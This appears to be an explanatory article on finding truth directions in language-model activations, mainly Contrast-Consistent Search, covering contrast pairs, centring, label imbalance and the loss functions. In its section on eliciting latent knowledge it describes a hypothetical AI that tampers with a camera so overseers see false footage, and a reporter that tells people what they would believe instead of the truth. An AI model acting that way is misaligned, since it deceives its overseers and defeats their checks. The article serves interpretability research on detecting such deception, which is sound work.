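# Finding truth directions in language models through negation consistency

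## What a truth probe is and why consistency might find one

A truth probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a statement is true from the numbers a language model computes while processing it, called activations or hidden states. Training the probe leaves the model unchanged. Most truth probes are linear, meaning they use a single direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. Researchers usually find this truth direction by training the probe on many statements labeled true or false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to find one without labels. Its method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one. Researchers have since disagreed about how much such a weak constraint can identify.

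### One sentence inside a model

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is an open-weight model from 2024 with about eight billion parameters. Given the sentence "The city of Paris is in France.", it splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and replaces each token with a vector, here a list of 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through 32 layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how each layer first moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, a step called attention, and then uses a small neural network to transform each token's vector separately. Information never moves from later tokens to earlier ones, so the vector for "city" contains nothing from "France", while the vector for the final full stop can contain information from the whole sentence. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's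 vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The vector at one token after one layer is an activation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe for each layer of this model on the activations at the full stop. If h is the activation and μ the average activation over the training statements, the probe computes

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

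where w is a list of 4,096 weights. The dot product multiplies each weight by the matching number and adds up the results, and the logistic function σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. It helps to picture w as an arrow. The probe measures how far along the arrow an activation lies and ignores everything at right angles to it. That arrow is the truth direction.

To fit w, Poulis and colleagues used 1,594 statements about cities, half of them true, and held back 30% for testing. From layer 4 onwards, the probe classified the held-back statements as true or false almost perfectly. But the directions found at early layers differ from those found at late layers, so "the model's truth direction" always refers to a direction at a particular layer, and usually at a particular token.

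### What a model outputs and what it encodes

One reason to look inside a model rather than ask it is that training makes it good at predicting text, and probable text is often false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) measured how well probability tracks truth in LLaMA-2-70B. The probability the model gave a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85 for plain statements about which country a city is in, but at −0.63 for the negated versions. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates France as the most probable country.

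Burns and colleagues list other ways a model's output can differ from the truth. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to get high ratings from people may make errors that the raters cannot detect. In such cases, the model may still encode the right answer in its activations. Such information is called latent knowledge, whether or not the model outputs it.

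Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned the problem of extracting a model's knowledge into a research programme. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor inside the AI forecasts what the camera will show after a series of actions, and people approve the actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere, but a person watching the footage sees only a diamond on its pedestal. They therefore want to train a "reporter", an extra output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state.

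People can supply training labels only for cases they understand, and two different reporters do equally well on those cases. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal state into an answer. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the footage would conclude. Their answers differ only when the action is too complicated for people to follow, which is when people need the reporter. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that training would produce the human simulator, but the labels don't rule it out, and they want methods that work even in the worst case.

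### The probability rule

The appeal of a consistency rule is that it holds for the questions nobody can answer as well as for the easy ones. It follows from two of the standard axioms of probability. If two statements cannot both hold, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities. And a statement that is certain to hold has probability one. Now A and not-A cannot both hold, so P(A or not-A) = P(A) + P(not-A). But "A or not-A" is certain to hold. Hence

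P(A) + P(not-A) = 1.

The probabilities of two answers must sum to one if the answers exclude each other and one of them has to be right. If they only exclude each other, the sum can be less than one. "Yes" and "No" meet both conditions when the question is clear-cut. Burns and colleagues also pair "positive" with "negative" for product and film reviews, which meets both conditions only if every review in the dataset is one or the other.

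Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the rule with the question of whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. Nobody knows the answer, but anyone's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should sum to one, and an observer can still check whether they do.

The rule is also weak. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement satisfies it, so CCS adds a second term to its loss to penalise such outputs. If p(A) and p(not-A) sum to one, then so do 1 − p(A) and 1 − p(not-A), so a probe for falsehood satisfies the rule whenever a probe for truth does. At best, then, the rule identifies the axis but not which end of it is "true".

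Burns and colleagues add the empirical hypothesis that few features in a language model besides truth are likely to have this structure. This is somewhat plausible at first, because negating a sentence doesn't change most facts about its topic or style. For example, a probe that detects whether a sentence mentions Paris gives 1 to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so its outputs sum to two instead of one and it fails the rule. But a probe that detects whether a text ends in "Yes" gives 1 and 0 to the two answers to a question and passes perfectly. Burns and colleagues therefore have to remove that feature beforehand, and critics dispute how many others remain. Across ten datasets, CCS probes answered about four percentage points more accurately on average than the models' own outputs. That is some evidence for the hypothesis, though accuracy on questions with known answers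 cannot show that nothing else obeys the rule.

### Separation, use and belief

Three claims about a direction are easy to confuse but need different evidence: that it separates true from false statements, that the model uses it, and that it represents what the model believes.

Separation is the easiest to test, since it only requires labelled statements the probe has not seen. But a probe that separates them might be picking up wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks this by training classifiers on short runs of words, with no access to activations, and finds them close to chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets. When trained on statements about cities and their negations, then tested on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, the wording classifier scored 0.50. The activation probes had scored 0.96 in LLaMA-2-13B and 0.99 in the 70B model. The probes did much worse when trained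 on "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y", scoring 0.07 in the 13B model and 0.55 in the 70B model. The wording classifier got every item wrong on this test. In the smaller model, the direction behaved much as a cue like "the bigger number comes first" would.

So a direction may separate one dataset very well and still be the wrong direction. The city probes of Poulis and colleagues are another example. In layers 4 to 10, they were nearly perfect on plain statements but almost always ranked true negated statements below false ones. How well a single direction works also depends on what the model has learned. In the small models studied in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a single direction falls further behind a full linear probe as the share of facts the model cannot produce rises.

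Testing whether a model uses a probe's direction requires changing the model's activations. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models a prompt with two statements already labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" for the model to label. They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", saved the activations, and swapped them one at a time into the Chicago run to see which swaps pushed the model towards answering TRUE. One group of activations that had this effect was at the statement's last word and full stop. They then shifted the activations in this group along various probe directions while the model labelled statements about Spanish vocabulary. They scored each direction from 0, for no effect, to 1, where the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true statements.

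In the 13B model, with both directions fitted to the city statements, the direction from logistic regression scored 0.13 and the direction from the average false activation to the average true one scored 0.77. Yet the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so a probe's accuracy is little evidence of whether the model uses its direction. A direction the model uses may also not represent truth. Marks and Tegmark fitted a direction to probable versus improbable *nonfactual* text, and it scored 0.70 even though it is a poor truth classifier overall. They suspect it scored this high because truth and probability nearly coincide among the Spanish statements.

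Belief asks for more again, and how much more depends on what one takes a belief to be. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where the model ought to be right.
- **Coherence:** it respects negation, conjunction and paraphrase.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works across subjects.
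- **Use:** the model draws on it in producing output.

Negation consistency is one part of coherence, which is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief representations. They note that "most Westerners believe this" can satisfy coherence just as truth does. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from what people commonly believe. A probe that tracked common belief would be a milder form of the human simulator.

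The difference between a belief and a representation of popular opinion matters even where the two agree. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective. But a representation of popular opinion that marks a popular error as "true" is not defective, because it correctly represents what most people believe.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a behaviourist account of belief, in which a model believes whatever it consistently outputs when asked directly, regardless of its internal states. On that account, no probe could uncover a belief that the model's consistent answers contradict, so anyone hoping to elicit latent knowledge needs an account closer to Herrmann and Levinstein's.

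### Why a next-token predictor might encode truth

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model could represent truth even if its objective is only to predict the next token. They say the well-known objection that such a model has no reason to represent truth confuses a system's objective with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans still track the truth in some domains. This argument seems right, but it only shows that a truth representation is possible. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a concrete way for one to arise.

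The argument starts from the observation that falsehoods cluster. In a corpus of news articles where annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false, about 2.1% of event mentions were false. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were independent. A model that has just processed a false claim can therefore predict the next claim better if it represents the first as false.

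Ravfogel and colleagues reduced this to sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject, another attribute. Think of "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can check the first pair and adjust its confidence about the second. When there are many possible attributes, the check reduces the average prediction loss by the entropy of ρ,

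−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ),

which is a full bit at ρ = 0.5 and only about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99, the value in their main experiments.

A one-layer transformer trained on 512 subjects and 512 attributes learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches it had memorised the facts, and it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even when the first pair was false. Only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, did a linear probe abruptly begin to separate true sequences from false ones. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised attribute after a false pair. The delay between the two phases grows as ρ rises. At ρ = 1, with no false sequences to learn from, the truth encoding never appeared in this fully trained model.

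Layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales every vector to the same length, makes the encoding linear. Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how in a simplified model with fixed token vectors and fixed attention. After training, the subject adds its memorised attribute and subtracts itself, while the attribute adds its memorised subject and subtracts itself. These terms cancel if the pair matches, but otherwise (as in "capital of France, Rome") they remain and make the vector longer.

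If all the coefficients in Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model are 1, a true pair leaves two components of size 1 at the attribute token, one for the token's identity and one for its position, so the squared length is 2. A false pair leaves four further components of size ½, which brings the squared length to 3. Before normalisation, the position component is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. Normalisation divides it by the length, giving 1/√2, about 0.71, for a true pair and 1/√3, about 0.58, for a false one, and a threshold between those values separates the two. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation no linear separator exists at this point in the toy model. At the next token, normalisation also enlarges the scores after a true pair, so the model predicts the second attribute more confidently.

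It is less clear how much of this applies to real models. Llama-3-8B does show the predicted sensitivity to context. The probability it gave the correct answer was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones, and shifting its activations from the "false" average towards the "true" average tended to raise that probability again. But in checkpoints from Pythia-6.9B's training, the truth signal grew gradually, began to grow before memorisation had levelled off, and built up over many layers. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that layer normalisation produces the signal in Pythia-6.9B, and they present their mechanism as one of possibly several ways a truth signal could arise.

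In the toy world, the "true" attribute is just the one that most often follows its subject in training. If the training data had paired France with Rome more often than with Paris, the same mechanism would have put Rome on the "true" side.

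## Building contrast pairs and preparing the activations

CCS trains a probe on pairs of activations, one from a text that asserts a claim and one from a text that denies it. Since the probe gets no labels, it can only find truth if truth is among the most prominent differences between the two activations. Most of the work before training goes into avoiding or subtracting other differences.

### Choosing the claims

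Every claim needs a definite answer. Burns and colleagues give "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 22+59=237?" as examples. A dataset gathered in practice may also contain claims with no right answer, and probes don't reliably score these as uncertain. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed solutions to school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset with political claims, such as that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. Ideally, a probe would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low, and political claims in between.

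To test this, Canavan and colleagues calculated what share of the total variance in the scores came from the spread among the maths scores. The share would be 50% if both sets of scores had the same distribution, and close to 100% if the political claims clustered in the middle. In Llama 3.1 70B, every method that had no labels for these claims stayed below 60%. The CCS probe largely sorted the examples by the dataset they came from, though Canavan and colleagues admit that their two kinds of text differ more sharply than is realistic.

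Burns and colleagues converted tasks with more than two answers into two-choice questions. For AG News, where the task is to sort news articles into four topics, they took each article's correct topic and a random wrong one, and listed them in random order as choice 1 and choice 2. Exactly one choice is then right, as the probability rule requires. They sampled 1,000 examples from each of their ten datasets (500 from the smallest) and trained on 60% of them. Because results vary with the wording, they wrote each example in about nine prompt formats.

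### Writing the opposite

The simplest pair is a question followed by "Yes" or "No":

- Is a cat a mammal? Yes
- Is a cat a mammal? No

The two texts are identical up to the last word. If the model passes information only from earlier words to later ones, their activations before that word are identical too. So apart from truth, the pair differs only in the answer word and what the model associates with it, such as agreement. That difference is roughly the same in every pair, which makes it fairly easy to subtract.

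Many datasets come with their own labels. Burns and colleagues turn a film review into the question 'Is the sentiment of "I loved this movie." positive or negative?' and append one of the two words. But these words have a tone themselves, and the true answer is always the one whose tone matches the review. A feature for "the answer matches the tone of the text" therefore coincides with truth in every pair, and adding more reviews won't separate the two. A probe that found this feature would do well on reviews but couldn't judge whether cats are mammals.

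Some labels are whole sentences, as in PIQA, a test of physical common sense where each answer describes a solution to a practical problem. The two solutions in a pair can differ in length, vocabulary and subject, and these differences vary from pair to pair, so there is no constant difference to subtract. Using "choice 1" and "choice 2" as the answers keeps the wording constant, but choosing an option still means choosing the solution it refers to.

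A third way is to insert "not":

- The city of Paris is in France.
- The city of Paris is not in France.

Both sentences end in a full stop instead of an answer word. They differ in polarity (one is affirmative and the other negated), and the negated sentence is one word longer. This difference in polarity is the same in every pair, like the difference between "Yes" and "No", but polarity can also change how the model represents truth. For example, the city probes of Poulis and colleagues ranked true negated statements below false ones at some layers.

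Inserting "not" also doesn't always produce an exact negation. "Maria has stopped smoking" and "Maria has not stopped smoking" both presuppose that she used to smoke. If she never did, neither sentence seems true, and a sensible reader could give both a low probability. Vague claims have a similar problem. Many people would be equally hesitant to call a man of 178 centimetres "tall" or "not tall". Adding "not" to a sentence with "all" can make it ambiguous. "All the guests did not eat meat" can mean that none of them did. On that reading, if half the guests ate meat, both this sentence and "All the guests ate meat" are false.

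In such cases it is possible that neither sentence is true, so the sum-to-one rule fails and the consistency loss would penalise a probe for being correct. Starting with "It is not the case that" removes the ambiguity with "all" and often helps with presuppositions, but makes the sentence less natural. Switching to "Yes" and "No" doesn't help with Maria, since answering "No" to "Has Maria stopped smoking?" also suggests she still smokes. For vague claims it is better to make the wording more precise ("is over 175 centimetres tall") or drop the claim.

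### Choosing the token and layer

The next step is to run the model on each text separately and save the vector that one layer outputs at one token. With 1,000 pairs and 4,096 numbers per vector, this gives two tables, one for the "Yes" texts and one for the "No" texts, each with 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns.

In a model that processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, the activation has to come from a token at or after the point where the two texts first differ. Burns and colleagues use the last token, which is usually the answer word or the last piece of it. But the activation doesn't have to come from the answer word. In one experiment, they put the label in the middle of the prompt, before the text of an Amazon review, and still took the activation at the end. Using DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, CCS classified 93.7% of the reviews correctly,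 about the same as with the usual prompts on a version of the model that had extra training.

Taking activations from one token later can change a method's accuracy a great deal. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) compared the answer token with the full stop after it, at layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. One of its methods, principal component analysis (PCA), takes the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. On statements about cities, PCA scored 99% at the answer token and 51%, roughly chance, at the full stop. The direction with the second-greatest variance scored 97% at the full stop, so the information was still there but truth was no longer the largest difference. CCS was much less sensitive to the choice of token on these statements, with a median accuracy of 99% at the answer token and 98% at the full stop. On film reviews,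 PCA did equally well at both tokens, so a comparison on one dataset may not predict the result on another.

In models with a separate encoder and decoder, such as T5, putting the proposed answer only into the decoder means the encoder receives the same question twice and its two activations are identical. So when Burns and colleagues read the encoder's activations, they gave it both the question and the answer. When they read the decoder's, they gave the question to the encoder and the answer to the decoder. They then used whichever half generally reached the lower CCS loss, which they could determine without labels.

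Choosing a layer is harder without labels. Burns and colleagues used the last layer for simplicity, although a middle layer sometimes worked better. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS did best on the ordinary version of GSM8K. In a follow-up to CCS, the research group EleutherAI used the "earliest informative layer", which is the first layer where a probe's AUROC margin above 0.5 reaches 95% of its maximum on validation data. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one, and 0.5 is chance level. The last two methods require labels, so a probe at the chosen layer is not entirely unsupervised, even if it is trained without them.

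### Centring the activations

At the answer token, the most obvious difference between the two activations is that one comes from "Yes" and the other from "No". To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues calculate the average activation of each group separately and subtract it. If φ(xᵢ⁺) is the activation of the "Yes" text for question i, φ(xᵢ⁻) that of the "No" text, and n the number of questions, the two averages are

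μ⁺ = (1/n) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ⁺) and μ⁻ = (1/n) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ⁻),

and the centred activations are

φ̃(xᵢ⁺) = φ(xᵢ⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(xᵢ⁻) = φ(xᵢ⁻) − μ⁻.

Centring each group separately makes both groups average zero along every direction, so they no longer form two separate clusters. If "Yes" adds the same vector to every activation, centring removes that vector. Subtracting one average from all the activations would move both clusters by the same amount and leave the gap between them.

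Burns and colleagues also rescale each group by its average vector length, but regard this as less essential. They centre each prompt format separately because the format itself affects the activations. A new question needs the same treatment before the probe can score it, which requires either the saved training averages or enough new questions to calculate new ones.

Centring can fail to remove the trace of the answer word if that trace varies between questions. For example, a dataset might be half short questions and half long ones, and along some direction the answer word might contribute +3 for "Yes" and −3 for "No" after short questions, but only +1 and −1 after long ones. The group averages are then +2 and −2. Subtracting them leaves +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No" after short questions, and −1 and +1 after long ones. These remaining values encode only the length of the question, but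 they are opposite within every pair and "Yes" has the higher value in half of the pairs, as one would expect from truth.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, propose a way to remove this kind of leftover. They average the two activations of each pair, so that truth roughly cancels out and features common to both texts remain. They then cluster the pairs by these averages, and centre and rescale each cluster separately. In the example, this would put short and long questions into different clusters and remove the answer word's trace from both. The method may help less with real distractors. When Canavan and colleagues added a professor's opinion to the GSM8K prompts, cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve the accuracy of CCS or PCA over ordinary centring.

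EleutherAI instead used LEACE, which edits activations so that a linear classifier can no longer recover chosen information from them. They erased information about which member of a pair and which paraphrase of the question an activation came from.

### The hidden dependence on balanced answers

Centring removes whatever the "Yes" texts have in common, which includes truth if most of them are true. Angsten and Hays (2023) noticed this in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* while trying to replicate the results of Burns and colleagues, who had balanced the number of questions whose correct answer was "Yes" or "No" in all their datasets. The overall numbers of true and false texts are equal even without this balancing, because each pair contains one of each.

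For example, suppose one coordinate of the activations is +1 for every true text and −1 for every false one. On this coordinate, the "Yes" text minus the "No" text is +2 if the correct answer is "Yes" and −2 if it is "No". If half the correct answers are "Yes", the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts each already average zero, so centring changes nothing and the variance of the differences is 4.

Now suppose 90% of the answers are "Yes". The "Yes" texts average 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the "No" texts average −0.8. After centring, the coordinates are:

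| Correct answer | Share of pairs | "Yes" text | "No" text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 90% | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| No | 10% | −1.8 | 1.8 | −3.6 |

The differences average zero, so their variance is

0.9 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 3.6² = 1.44.

Before centring, the average squared difference was still 4. If a share q of the answers is "Yes", the variance after centring is 16q(1 − q), which is 2.56 at 80%, about 0.16 at 99% and zero at 100%.

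Another feature can now have a higher variance than truth. Say the prompts mention a professor who backs "Yes" in half of the pairs and "No" in the other half, regardless of the correct answer, and the model encodes the professor's agreement as +0.75 and disagreement as −0.75. The paired differences are +1.5 or −1.5, with a variance of 2.25. PCA would select truth if the correct answers were balanced, but the professor's opinion if 90% of them were "Yes". The confidence loss in CCS also favours directions along which paired activations lie far apart, although CCS doesn't simply maximise variance.

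Imbalance also causes errors even when the probe uses the correct direction. In the table, the true text still has the higher coordinate in every pair, but for 90% of the pairs the gap has shrunk from 2 to 0.4. Noise in real activations can reverse a gap of 0.4 much more easily. Angsten and Hays illustrate a case in which a third of the answers are "Yes" and centring reverses one pair in three, so even a probe along the true axis is right only 66.7% of the time.

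Centring lowers every difference in the example by 1.6 but keeps the pairs in the same order, so moving the threshold from 0 to −1.6 would undo the errors. This shift alone would hardly affect AUROC, which depends only on order. But when Angsten and Hays under-sampled one answer in the IMDB film reviews, both accuracy and AUROC fell, and the drop became considerable at a ratio of 20 to 80. This suggests that the search also found a worse direction. On RTE, where the task is to decide whether one text implies another, the decline was milder and became considerable at about 10 to 90. On some datasets, CCS was surprisingly robust to imbalance.

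Results from newer models are also mixed. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions among the GSM8K training claims. When all the claims were correct, CCS and PCA did significantly worse than with balanced claims, as the arithmetic predicts. When all were incorrect, both methods did at least as well as with balanced claims. The toy example can't explain this difference because it treats the two extremes alike. It assumes that every true text has exactly the same coordinate, though. If a model represents some wrong solutions as more clearly wrong than others, that variation survives centring and a probe could learn from it. This doesn't explain why correct solutions would vary so much less.

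The imbalance is likely to be worst where a truth probe would be most useful. Angsten and Hays give the example of asking whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic for humanity, where one hopes the answer is nearly always "No". Canavan and colleagues tested a milder version, using sequences of computer commands that were either safe or designed to install malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, the only method to exceed an AUROC of 0.75 was a probe trained instead on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It reached 0.87 in the 70B model but only 0.67 in the 8B model.

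One can sometimes balance the answers without knowing them. If each question comes with two options of its own, such as two attempted solutions to a maths problem, putting them in random order makes "choice 1" correct about half the time. This doesn't help with the catastrophe question, where the options are always "catastrophic" and "safe". Even in random order, the true text in nearly every pair would be the one that calls the plan safe. A probe for "safe" would then do as well as a probe for truth, except on the rare catastrophic plans, which are the ones that matter.

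Canavan and colleagues suggest using the model's own answers as rough labels and resampling until the labels are balanced. They didn't test this, and they point out that the rough labels may follow a distractor. Using LEACE instead of centring doesn't solve the problem either, because erasing the trace of "Yes" also erases truth to the extent that the two coincide. Centring clusters separately also requires balanced answers within each cluster.

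### What to fix before training

Many of these choices can raise or lower a probe's accuracy, and trying several and keeping the best one amounts to using labels. It is therefore better to settle them in advance and report them with the results:

- where the claims come from, and the rule for excluding those without a definite answer
- the full wording of both texts in a pair, including spaces, line breaks and the order of options
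- the token and the layer, and whether known answers played any part in choosing them
- which texts go into each average, and whether test questions use the training averages
- the share of "Yes" answers, or a rough estimate of it, and whether balancing them required labels

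## Fitting a probe with the consistency and confidence losses

Once the activations are centred, fitting a CCS probe means finding a direction along which the "Yes" and "No" texts lie far apart for most questions. Burns and colleagues define a loss that is low when a probe's two outputs look like the probabilities of opposite claims, and use gradient descent to search for the probe with the lowest loss.

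### The two losses

The probe has the same form as one trained on labels, plus a number b that moves all the outputs up or down. For a text x with centred activation φ̃(x), it computes

p(x) = σ(w · φ̃(x) + b)

If p⁺ is the output for the "Yes" text of a question and p⁻ the output for its "No" text, the two losses for that pair are

consistency loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

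where min picks the smaller of the two outputs. The CCS loss is the sum of both, averaged over all the pairs.

Suppose a probe gives 0.8 to "Is a cat a mammal? Yes" and 0.3 to "Is a cat a mammal? No". The outputs sum to 1.1, which is 0.1 more than 1, so the consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The smaller output is 0.3, so the confidence loss is 0.3² = 0.09. The total loss for the pair is 0.10.

The two outputs also give two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", namely 0.8 and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. CCS averages them:

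p("Yes") = ½ (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻) = 0.75

This is above 0.5, so the predicted answer is "Yes", provided that high outputs mean "true".

Gradient descent changes each output according to how steeply the loss rises with it. In this example the slope is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 for p⁺ and 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.8 for p⁻, so the main effect is to lower p⁻, the output for the "No" text. If p⁺ stayed at 0.8, the loss would reach its minimum of 0.02 at p⁻ = 0.1.

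The confidence loss always pushes down the lower output in a pair, so training tends to widen whatever difference the probe starts with. But every pair shares the same w, and a change that separates one pair's outputs can bring another's closer together. The average loss gets low only if a single direction separates most pairs at once, and the hope is that truth is such a direction.

### Why neither loss works alone

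A probe can make either loss on its own zero or nearly zero without using the activations. If w = 0, the probe gives every text the same output k. If b is also 0, k is 0.5, so every pair sums to one and the consistency loss is zero. If b is instead a large negative number, k and the confidence loss are both almost 0.

Burns and colleagues also interpret the confidence loss as the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. But the loss alone only requires the probe to classify at least one text in each pair as false, so a probe that classifies both as false also satisfies it.

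With both losses, a constant output k costs

(2k − 1)² + k² = 5k² − 4k + 1

which is lowest at k = 0.4. The last column below uses a later correction to the confidence loss.

| Constant output | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Total with corrected confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
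| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) uses the minimum of 0.20 as a benchmark. A probe with a higher loss satisfies the two requirements less well than one that ignores its input.

The confidence loss does more than exclude constant outputs. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on Llama-2-7b with the consistency loss alone, and accuracy was 60% to 70% on five datasets where full CCS scored 87% to 100%. They then blocked the constant solution by fixing the length of w at 1 and removing the directions along which the training activations don't vary. Accuracy was still only 58% to 74%.

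This is because activations barely differ along many of the remaining directions. A probe along one of these directions gives every text an output close to 0.5, so its two outputs for each pair sum to almost one whatever the texts mean. The confidence loss favours directions along which the activations are spread out, and in carefully built contrast pairs the truth direction is often one of them.

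### The downward bias

The original confidence loss rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. For example, a pair with outputs 0.7 and 0.1 has the mirror image 0.3 and 0.9. Each pair's sum is 0.2 away from 1, so both have a consistency loss of 0.04, and the more extreme output in each is 0.1 away from 0 or 1. But the confidence loss is 0.01 for the first pair and 0.09 for the second, so the total losses are 0.05 and 0.13. Training therefore favors pairs that sum to slightly less than 1, although this bias has nothing to do with truth.

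Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, corrected the bias by also counting the distance from 1:

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

Both pairs in the example now have a loss of 0.05, and the best constants are 0.4 and 0.6. Schouten and Bloem adopted the correction, but some implementations still use the original loss, including the one in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detection methods. "The CCS loss" may therefore refer to different quantities in different papers.

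### Running the search

The loss can have several local minima, so the result depends on where the search starts. The full procedure of Burns and colleagues is:

1. Centre and rescale the "Yes" activations and the "No" activations separately.
2. Choose w and b at random, scaled so that together they form a vector of length 1.
3. Compute p⁺ and p⁻ for the training pairs, and from them the average loss.
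4. Adjust w and b to reduce the loss, using the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01, for 1,000 passes through the data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are ten fitted probes, and keep the one with the lowest loss.
6. For a new question, centre its two activations, compute p⁺ and p⁻, and average p⁺ with 1 − p⁻.

None of these steps uses a label, and fitting so few numbers is fast.

AdamW is a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight and shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Once a direction puts the two texts of every pair on opposite sides of the threshold, making w longer lowers the loss by moving the outputs closer to 0 and 1, without changing any answers. The shrinking, known as weight decay, counteracts this lengthening. In Roger's experiments, removing AdamW's default weight decay of 0.01 made the loss on new pairs much worse and accuracy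 somewhat lower.

The effect of the random start varies by dataset. Schouten and Bloem ran CCS from 30 starts on each of nine datasets. At the answer token, accuracy on statements about cities hardly varied. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points. Keeping only the lowest-loss run hides this variation, and it helps only if a lower loss goes with higher accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues report all 50 of their runs because they wanted to know how robust the method is. They also set weight decay to zero and used a learning rate of 0.001 for Chinchilla, a large model from DeepMind, so their probes differ from the 2022 probes in more than the loss.

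The original code is a poor starting point for a replication. An unsigned list, *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, notes that the linear probe in the public repository lacked the logistic function, so its outputs could fall outside the range 0 to 1. It also notes that the code normalised the activations before splitting them into training and test sets, so the test questions influenced the averages used for normalisation. Roger recommends using either his own modified version or EleutherAI's.

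### What the averaged prediction depends on

Although training uses both outputs, the predicted answer depends only on which is higher. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that the average exceeds 0.5 exactly when p⁺ > p⁻. Because the logistic function always increases with its input, this is the same as

w · (φ̃⁺ − φ̃⁻) > 0

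where φ̃⁺ and φ̃⁻ are the centred activations of the two texts. The number b has dropped out. A probe could give 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.8 to the "No" text, in effect calling both true, and the prediction would still be "Yes" with an average of 0.55. It follows that CCS can answer questions well without there being any threshold that separates true texts from false ones. Fry and colleagues show a case of this with a T5 model on BoolQ, a dataset of yes–no questions.

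They also argue against reading the outputs as probabilities. They fitted one probe to the encoder of UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, and another to its decoder, again on BoolQ. The encoder probe's outputs suggested much greater confidence than the decoder probe's, but its accuracy was 52.3%, close to guessing, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe. So an average of 0.75, as in the cat example, does not mean that three out of four such answers are correct. To use the number that way, one would first have to compare the outputs with known answers.

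### The sign problem

Like the probability rule behind it, the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". If the probe had given 0.3 to the "Yes" text about cats and 0.8 to the "No" text, the loss would again be 0.10, but the probability of "Yes" would be 0.25 instead of 0.75. With the symmetric confidence loss, reversing w and b turns every output p into 1 − p and leaves the loss unchanged. The original loss can differ between the two versions, but only because a pair of outputs that sums to less than one gets a lower loss than its reversed counterpart. The random start largely determines which version a run ends up with.

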